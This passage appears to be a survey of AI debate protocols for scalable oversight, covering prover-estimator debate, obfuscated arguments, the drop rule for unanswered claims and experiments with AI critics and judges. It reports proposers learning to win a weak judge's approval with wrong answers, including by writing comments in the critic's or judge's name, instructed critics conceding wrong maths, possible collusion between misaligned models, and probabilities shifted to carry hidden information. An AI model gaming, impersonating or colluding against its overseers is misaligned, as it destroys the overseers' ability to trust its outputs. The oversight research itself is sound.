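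Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result in general. For any dishonest proposer, there is an estimator whose probabilities the proposer can't tell apart from the truth, and which needs only somewhat more computing power than the proposer. The proof constructs this estimator by repeatedly correcting a first guess, but each correction uses the true answers, which are infeasible to compute. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but training would have to find it. The bound on the estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so the proposer has to split each question into only a few.

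### What stability requires

The estimator can use the same method against a correct argument. Suppose a true answer rests on four hundred claims, all true and all essential. The estimator can say that exactly one is false but that it doesn't know which. Its estimate for each claim is then off by only 0.25 percentage points, so an honest proposer can point to only a tiny error, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the answer.

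To rule this out, the protocol requires the proposer's argument to be stable. If the estimator's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, its implied probability for the main claim must be within ρ × ε of the truth, where ρ measures how much small errors can grow. ρ is 400 for an argument that needs all four hundred claims, and 2 for one that needs both of two claims. The first version of the paper required ρ to be below 1, so that errors shrank at each level. A revised version allows larger values, but the difference in reward between honest and dishonest proposers then shrinks roughly as 1/ρ^d over d levels.

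An honest proposer needs stability to be sure of winning, but an estimator can beat a dishonest proposer even without it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol as returning no answer to questions where stability fails. The protocol therefore keeps obfuscated arguments from winning, but it sometimes fails to reward long honest ones because it doesn't solve the problem of telling the two apart.

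This problem is more serious in some subjects than in others. A mathematical proof usually fails if any step does, so it isn't stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit proofs for software to check, and use debate for messier claims that draw on several kinds of evidence. They also show that a proposer can make an unstable argument stable by gathering enough independent evidence for each claim and taking a vote. But the protocol can't check that the evidence is independent, so ten studies that used the same faulty instrument would count as ten votes instead of one.

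### Letting chance pick the claim

In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining answers to subquestions, such as "the claim is true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it". They also agree on a limit for ρ and on the number of levels, d. The proposer answers the main question, and then each round goes as follows:

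1. The proposer breaks the current question into subquestions and answers all of them. If the agreed rule, applied to those answers, doesn't give the answer the proposer is defending, the proposer loses.
2. The critic calculates ρ for this set of answers. If ρ is above the limit, the proposer loses for having made an argument that is too sensitive to errors.
3. Otherwise, the critic picks one subquestion at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. The proposer must defend its answer to that subquestion in the next round.

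After d rounds, the human judge answers the one question that remains. The proposer wins if its answer matches the judge's.

The critic gives each subquestion a weight, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. It chooses the weights to make their sum over all the subquestions as small as possible, and that minimum is ρ. The critic then picks each subquestion with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If the proposer's conclusion is false, the subquestions it answered wrongly have a total weight of at least 1, so the critic has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking one of them. Over d rounds, the chance that the critic picks a false answer every time is at least 1 in ρ^d.

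The paper's example is a claim that depends on a majority of 99 published papers. The table shows the minimum chance of catching a false answer in a single three-round debate, if every round has the same structure. The last row adds a stricter rule for comparison.

| Rule and the proposer's answers | Errors needed to overturn the claim | ρ | Minimum chance of catching a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
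| Majority, with 66 papers in favour | 17 | Just under 4 | 1 in 64 |
| Majority, with 50 papers in favour | 1 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 papers must be in favour | 1 | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

With 66 papers in favour, repeating the debate about 190 times would catch a false answer 95% of the time, even though the full argument has nearly a million claims at its lowest level. If the limit for ρ were 4, the proposer would lose immediately in the other two cases, even with a true answer.

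Li and colleagues' guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. First, it holds for every question rather than only on average over many. Second, each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy can depend in complicated ways on the proposer it faces. Li and colleagues expect their kind of equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training.

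However, the new protocol doesn't find the false claim in the logic example any faster. Each split produces two claims that must both be true, so ρ is 2 in every round. With ten rounds, the overseer catches the proposer in an average of one in 1,024 debates. To catch it 95% of the time, the overseer would need about 3,070 debates, which is more work than checking all 1,024 claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such an argument if it can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. If an argument has d levels and the same ρ at every split, any reliable method needs a number of questions roughly proportional to ρ^d.

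The critic doesn't use its own opinion in this protocol. It calculates some weights and makes a random choice, which ordinary software could do. The critic's ignorance therefore doesn't weaken the protocol, but whatever the critic does know is wasted. A developer could let the critic name a false answer when it recognizes one and choose at random when it doesn't, which could only improve the chance of catching a false conclusion. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could get past their limit by using the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer.

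Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, do without an opponent because they worry that debate requires two equally capable models, at least one of which tells the truth. In one of their protocols, a single AI system shows a verifier that it correctly carried out a long computation in which some steps depend on human judgment. The protocol works if a small fraction of wrong judgments would not change the result, because the verifier can then check a sample. If at least 5% of the judgments would have to be wrong to change the result, 59 random checks have at least a 95% chance of finding an error when the result is wrong. If a single wrong judgment could change the result, the verifier may have to check them all.

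Chen and colleagues think it is natural to require this robustness of anything that relies on human judgment, because people make mistakes. Developers could often add it by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

### Agents that didn't learn the game

Whether models can learn to play these games is a separate question. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on prover-estimator debate using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The proposer and estimator both started as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger models (GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) stood in for the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

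The estimator trained every iteration. Its score was the squared difference between its probability for a subclaim and the judge's verdict of 0 or 1. The proposer trained every fifth iteration, with rewards for finding subclaims the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

Neither the estimator nor the proposer learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its probabilities didn't steadily improve. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Guan and Hou saw similar results with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, although training the largest for 120 iterations took four days.

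A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model suggests why. The proposer's first subclaim didn't represent the claim it was supposed to support, and the next was barely related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it was given the passage. Bad subclaims made the judge's verdicts less reliable, so both models learned from worse feedback.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from a mismatch between the theory's incentives and how models learn, and not merely from scale. Their experiment can't really separate the two explanations, because a model that can't break a reading question into relevant parts isn't yet playing the game the theorems describe, and today's leading models are far more capable than the ones they trained. They also used short debates and never tested obfuscated arguments, so their results don't show whether the protocol would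 stop a proposer from using such arguments.

The experiment does illustrate the gap in the proof, which shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find it. Guan and Hou recommend first making sure that the judge's verdicts are reliable, then collecting sensible subclaims, training the estimator on those alone, and only then training both models together, with obfuscated arguments tested last.

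### Which protocols still need a drop rule?

One of the theoretical protocols still uses the drop rule. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the method from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The proposer goes through a computation one step at a time, giving a probability for each result. The critic can stop the debate at any step, and the verifier then tests only that step. If the critic never stops the debate, the verifier credits every step and the proposer wins.

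This is reasonable because the proposer writes out the whole argument in steps that the critic can check. The critic's silence is therefore some evidence that the argument is correct, at least if the critic is honest. The drawback, as with any complete opening, is a limit on the argument's length.

Even here, small errors can go unchallenged, because the verifier has to tolerate slight inaccuracies and a critic gains nothing by stopping the debate over one. Holland and colleagues show that a proposer can shift many of its probabilities slightly in the same direction and still win with the correct answer. These shifts can convey information about an unrelated matter, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The researchers propose having the critic look for persistent discrepancies across several rounds as well as errors in single steps.

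| Protocol | What happens to a step nobody contests | Does it need a drop rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | The verifier accepts it | Yes |
| Prover-estimator debate | The estimator has to give it a probability anyway | No |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | It might come up in the random choice, and gets no credit if it doesn't | No |
| Chen and colleagues' protocol for robust computations | The verifier might check it, and there is no opponent to contest it | No |

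A judge with an ordinary claim ledger could borrow an idea from prover-estimator debate and ask the critic for a probability for the whole answer as well as for each claim. In the logic example, an honest critic would give every claim a 99.9% chance of being true and the answer no chance. The judge would then know that the critic hadn't accepted the answer, even though it had no objection to any particular claim.

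A dishonest critic could report the same numbers about a sound argument, so the numbers alone shouldn't defeat the answer. But when a critic reports them, the judge should stop crediting claims for going unanswered and check some at random instead. If the answer depends on every one of a thousand claims, the judge won't learn much from a few random checks, and the overseer will have to check them all or go without a verdict.

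## What have experiments shown about unanswered claims?

No published experiment seems to have tested the drop rule, which tells judges to treat unanswered claims as conceded. An experimenter could easily test it by giving two groups of judges the same debates, telling only one group to apply the rule, and comparing how often each group is right. Prasad and Nguyen came closest when they asked their judges to note dropped arguments, but they gave all the judges the same instructions.

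Other researchers have written rules about silence for the debaters and let the judges decide for themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), AI debaters could concede, challenge or ignore an objection, but an ignored objection stayed open, and their opponents could keep raising it if it was important. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes a debater that keeps a flow, a tree that marks each claim as proposed or attacked, and uses it to choose what to say next.

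The missing experiment would also take few resources, because researchers can rerun judges on saved debates. Until someone runs it, the only evidence is from experiments designed to answer other questions.

### How often is a critic right to agree?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal in May 2026, has the most useful numbers. A proposer wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle. A critic read the answer and declared whether it agreed. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems, which hidden tests could check, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where every cell of a grid has to match.

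Under its instructions, the critic could win by agreeing with a correct answer and would lose by rejecting one, so it had no reason to object to everything. Elasky and colleagues counted how often each critic agreed with correct and wrong answers. A likelihood ratio for each critic's agreement can be calculated from those counts.

| Critic (and judge) | Task | Wrong answers the critic agreed with | Agreement multiplies the odds of "correct" by | Objection multiplies the odds of "wrong" by | Correct answers: overall, and when the critic agreed |
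|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Gemini 3 Flash) | Puzzles | 22% | 4.4 | 58 | 63%, 88% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Qwen3.5-35B) | Programs | 27% | 3.5 | 15 | 74%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (Qwen3-4B) | Programs | 37% | 2.2 | 3.8 | 65%, 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | Puzzles | 51% | 1.9 | 18 | 61%, 74% |
| gpt-oss-120B (gpt-oss-20B) | Programs | 53% | 1.8 | 11 | 68%, 79% |

So a critic's agreement did track the truth, but less closely than the multiplier of 6 in the migration example. A judge who treated agreement as final would have accepted a wrong answer in 9% to 26% of the cases where the critic agreed. Objections were much stronger evidence than agreement for every critic. (The figure of 58 for Gemini rests on a single mistaken objection, so it could easily be far too high or too low.)

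Critics usually agreed with wrong answers because they accepted the proposer's framing of the problem. A review of the transcripts found this pattern in at least 85% of the mistaken agreements. On a puzzle, for example, the critic would adopt the proposer's rule and check that the grid followed it, but not whether the rule fitted the examples. As with the PostgreSQL version premise, a critic who takes the rule for granted can check everything else and find nothing wrong.

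Silence about one claim should usually be weaker evidence than explicit agreement with a whole answer, although a single claim may be easier to check than a whole program. In a pilot on mathematics, a critic listed the step that the proposer's solution depended on and accepted it without checking. The final answer happened to be right, so a count based on final answers would have included this as a sound agreement. A developer who wants a likelihood ratio for individual claims needs to know which claims are true.

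Even the labels on final answers can be wrong. Elasky and colleagues reviewed BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, and found problems with the instructions or tests in 57% of its 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. A critic who agreed with a ten-day answer would have been recorded as missing an error.

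### What the judges did with it

Debate helped three of the five judges. Adding the critic raised macro-F1 by 14.0 percentage points for the larger Qwen pairing, 14.0 for Gemini and 15.7 for Opus, compared with when the judge heard only the proposer defend its answer. With a plainer judge's prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing was 7.3 points. Adding the critic made no detectable difference for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pairing.

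Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to whether the critic offered a "usable advantage", which requires the critic to classify answers better than the judge would alone and the judge to check what the critic says. In both unsuccessful pairings, the critic classified answers only about as well as the judge, and the judges largely stopped checking. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done some verification of its own 67% to 82% of the time, depending on the format, compared with 16% to 31% when a critic was present. The judges in the successful pairings kept checking in at least 78% of cases.

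Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and both parts of the condition failed together, so it is unclear which one matters more. Claude Opus labelled the transcripts, and no person checked a sample. A later post by the same group, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added mathematics problems, and debate failed there too for the smaller Qwen pairing. Judges in the unsuccessful pairings tended to summarize the arguments rather than check them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check.

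This is a problem for the drop rule, which exists to let judges skip some of their checks. The judges that skipped them got no benefit from debate, but didn't become less accurate. The successful judges ended up with scores within about three points of the critic's own, which suggests they were already giving its opinion a lot of credit. When Opus 4.5 could see the critic's opinion, it accepted correct answers 33.3 percentage points more often than when it read the answers alone, and wrong answers 8.5 points more often.

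A critic helps less when the judge can do the work itself. Replacing the Qwen judge with a model as large as the critic cut debate's gain from 14.0 points to 3.3. Nearly all of that drop occurred because the larger model judged better without a critic.

Some of the published transcripts show what a drop rule might have changed. In one, the proposer's program was correct and the critic agreed, but the judge rejected it, saying that it would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just above the one the judge quoted prevents that. Treating the agreed answer as settled would have produced the right verdict.

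In another, a critic missed one update while working through the code, and so claimed that a correct program gave the wrong output. The proposer pointed out the missing update, but the critic just repeated its calculation. A ledger would show the proposer's point as unanswered, and crediting it would again have been right.

By contrast, the AI judge in a puzzle debate between two copies of Opus 4.6 credited a good objection that the critic had raised and then abandoned. Tournament judges who follow the *General Debate Judge Guide* would disregard an argument that its own side had stopped making. The AI judge checked the objection against the training examples and correctly rejected an answer that was wrong in 165 cells. It had accepted the same answer when it heard only the proposer.

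In the fourth case, a critic correctly pointed out in its last speech that a program failed when the input was zero, though it misstated what the program printed. The judge missed the failure, described a special case for zero that wasn't in the code, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. A ledger entry marked "no reply due" might have prompted the judge to recheck the code. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts don't show how often a drop rule would help or hurt.

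### What do later turns add?

A drop rule matters more in a long debate, where each side has several chances to answer or stay silent. But Elasky and colleagues found that most of the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement. After seeing only the answer and that statement, the three successful judges gave the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Rebuttals also roughly doubled the cost of the Opus debates, from $0.76 to $1.55 per puzzle. The smaller Qwen judge changed its verdict more often, from rejection to acceptance 104 times and the other way 28 times, but its scores didn't improve.

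If one critique is enough, the drop rule has little to apply to. The critic can leave parts of the answer unchallenged, but the proposer can't drop an objection because it never gets another turn. However, these debaters had not been trained to debate, and the researchers say that rebuttals might still be useful during such training.

Results from Arcadia Alignment, published in July 2026, suggest that they might. David Gould and colleagues there imitated training by selection. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker model scored every exchange. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew n solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. If a pool contains N solutions and one of them ranks r-th from the bottom, the chance of keeping it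 is

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With N = 50 and n = 10, the candidate the judge rates highest has an 18% chance of being selected, up from 2% with a single draw. Raising n therefore selects more strongly for proposer outputs that the judge prefers.

Without a critic, that pressure made programming answers more likely to win and less likely to be correct. Adding a critique removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The extra turns helped more than giving the proposer an equal amount of extra thinking. For formal proofs, extra thinking worked better than debate. The main results cover only 28 questions, which the team picked because Sonnet usually got them wrong.

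None of this improvement came from crediting unanswered claims, because the critics and proposers were told never to concede. The critic also had to pick the one to three strongest flaws. It had no hidden reasoning in which to test them first, so it often proposed and withdrew several flaws in public before finding a real one, and by then the judge was suspicious.

One of the most persuasive critiques shows why a judge shouldn't credit every statement in an objection, even when the objection succeeds. The program was supposed to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a branching path. For a centre with two neighbours, the program gave 6. The critic said the correct figure was 4, and the judge was sure the program was wrong. The program was wrong, but the correct figure is 5, because the walk takes one step out, one step back, and an average of three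 more to reach the other neighbour. If the proposer had left this objection unanswered, a strict drop rule would have put the critic's false figure in the ledger.

People may use debates differently than weaker AI models do. In October 2026, Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 participants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known scientific developments. People who judged alone were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy didn't improve among people who heard from only one advocate (51.3% before and 48.8% afterwards).

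Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. But the comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the stronger models began with little room to improve. When the researchers gave half the judges a true background belief and half a false one, to match the mix of beliefs among the people, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, so the paper's title is a little too sweeping.

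Claude Sonnet 4's results are more worrying. After the debates, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had a true background belief, but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had a false one. The judge apparently read the same arguments as support for whatever it already believed. A drop rule could restrain such a judge by making it count unanswered claims it would otherwise dismiss, but it would also make a well-informed judge count false claims that go unanswered. In this study, debaters had 100 words per turn and could not concede, so they may have left many points unanswered only because they lacked room.

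### Training removes the useful silences

Kenton and colleagues ran the most relevant training experiment, published in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to play both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was kept fixed during training. It gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. The proposer's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

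| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The known correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's opinion and training on the truth. The gain of two points is small, and the researchers warn that their statistics overstate its certainty because several attempts at the same question aren't independent. The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, but without one it fell as the proposer learned to win the judge's approval with wrong answers.

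The unopposed proposer sought approval partly by writing comments in the name of the judge or the absent critic, including comments in which the critic could find nothing wrong. A ledger keeper should therefore accept a concession only if it appears in the critic's own turn.

The real critic often conceded early in training but rarely later. Its default instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it ended up behaving like a critic told to find the strongest evidence against every solution. Conceding earned nothing, while a complaint about an ambiguous word earned an eighth of a point if it swayed one of the eight verdicts. The critics learned both to quibble over wording and to point out steps that the proposer really had skipped.

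A critic that objects to almost everything gives the judge little information through its silence, because it is so rarely silent. Suppose an answer makes 400 claims, of which 396 are true. If the critic stays silent on 60% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, it leaves about 238 unanswered, and a judge with an hour has 22 seconds for each of the other 162. Now suppose that training reduces those rates to 3% and 0.5%. Silence is still six times as likely on a true claim as on a false one, so each silence is as informative as before, but there are only about 12 of them. The judge has nine seconds for each of the 388 disputed claims, about the same as with no critic.

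The ratio can also fall toward 1 if the critic objects to everything it has room for, because which few claims it leaves unanswered then depends on where it ran out of space.

Kenton's critics could write at most 150 words and were told to report "the single, outcome-changing error" and leave out minor issues. Even a critic that never conceded therefore passed over most steps in a long solution. Training removed the informative silences, in which the critic confirmed a solution, but critics still left steps unanswered because of the word limit.

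The critic could probably judge solutions better than its arguments suggested. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. So a critic's own classifications could be good evidence even when its arguments are not. But the classification training used known answers, which an overseer wouldn't have for the questions that need a debate.

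A critic can also concede too readily. The team told some critics to mislead the judge, and at first these critics often accepted mathematics that was plainly wrong. In a footnote to their blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues warn that two already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge. Their agreement would then be no evidence that a claim is true, however reliable the critic had been in tests.

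Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found that selecting the most effective critiques barely improved on an ordinary prompted critic. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic was no better than no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia selected from answers the proposer could already write, whereas a proposer in training can keep learning what a fixed critic misses. If so, freezing the critic after measuring its silence wouldn't keep the measurement valid.

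Random checks would help detect such a change. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes that a judge review every answer that an auditor flags, plus a random share of the rest. The same could work for dropped claims. Suppose the judge checks 5% of them, or about 12 of the 238 in the example. About one dropped claim in 600 is false if the critic's silence is as informative as assumed, compared with one in 100 if it is uninformative. Over a hundred debates, the judge would make about 1,200 checks and find about two false claims in the first case and 12 in the second. The paper points out that all these rates can drift as the models adapt, so the checks have to continue throughout training.

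Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped the judge they had weakened by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. Without a rebuttal, the critic relied mostly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. With a rebuttal, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics, and the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. However, the proposer also learned to make its rebuttals emphatic and accusatory.

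### Ten objections and three answers

Kenton's team had to limit the length of critiques to get these results. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate. The team tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, with a penalty that grew the further a critique went over, and all three kept training stable. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The researchers regret that a limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

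A word limit doesn't prevent flooding, in which one side makes more points than the other has room to answer. A critic can fit ten 15-word objections into 150 words. If the proposer also has 150 words but needs 50 for each answer, it can answer three. A strict drop rule then counts the other seven as conceded, even if all ten are baseless.

Even with equal budgets, the debater who alleges a mistake has an advantage, because alleging a mistake usually takes fewer words than showing that there isn't one. In the migration debate, "the new column may break existing queries" takes seven words, but the proposer may have to go through the queries to answer it.

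Treating silence as evidence limits the damage. Suppose one of the ten objections is sound, and the proposer has room to refute only three of the nine baseless ones. The sound objection and six baseless ones then go unanswered. The likelihood ratio is 1 / (6/9) = 1.5, so the chance that a given unanswered objection is sound rises only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 7. If the proposer had room for nine answers, the only unanswered objection would be the sound one. The judge therefore needs to know whether the silent side had room to reply.

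Developers could change the limits in several ways:

| Limit | Objections | Answers | Left unanswered | Words for the judge to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words each | 10 | 3 | 7 | 300 |
| 150 words for the critic, 500 for the proposer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 650 |
| 45 words for the critic, 150 for the proposer | 3 | 3 | 0 | 195 |
| 150 words each, at most three objections | 3 | 3 | 0 | 300 |

Giving the proposer 500 words would allow a complete reply, but the proposer could then abuse the space as the critic did. Cutting the critic to 45 words would leave 15 for each objection, which is rarely enough to explain an error in a proof. A cap of three objections looks best, since the critic can spend 50 words on each. The critic loses little by leaving out the others, because one fatal flaw is enough to defeat the answer. The critic might pack several complaints into one objection, so the ledger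 keeper would have to count them separately and ignore any beyond the third.

However, a cap on objections makes the same problem worse on the proposer's side. Kenton's limits applied to critiques and rebuttals but not to the original solution. If a solution makes 400 claims and the critic may contest three, the critic must leave 397 unanswered. A strict drop rule would reward the proposer for writing at length, and the judge would learn almost nothing from the critic's silence about any one of them.

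Capping the proposer's claims as well would restore the balance. OpenAI's 2020 rules did this, which works for a debate that narrows to one point at a time. If an answer needs all four hundred claims, the developer could have the critic mark every claim in the ledger and exempt the marks from its word limit. The critics in Kenton's study already had unlimited hidden reasoning, so they could check many more claims than they could discuss. The critic also couldn't be emphatic in a list of marks.

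Without such marks, the judge can at least check how much of its word limit the silent side used. A critic that stops after 60 of its 150 words had room for another objection and chose not to make one. If the critic used all 150, the judge can't tell whether it accepted the remaining claims or ran out of space, so the judge should leave the odds of those claims unchanged.
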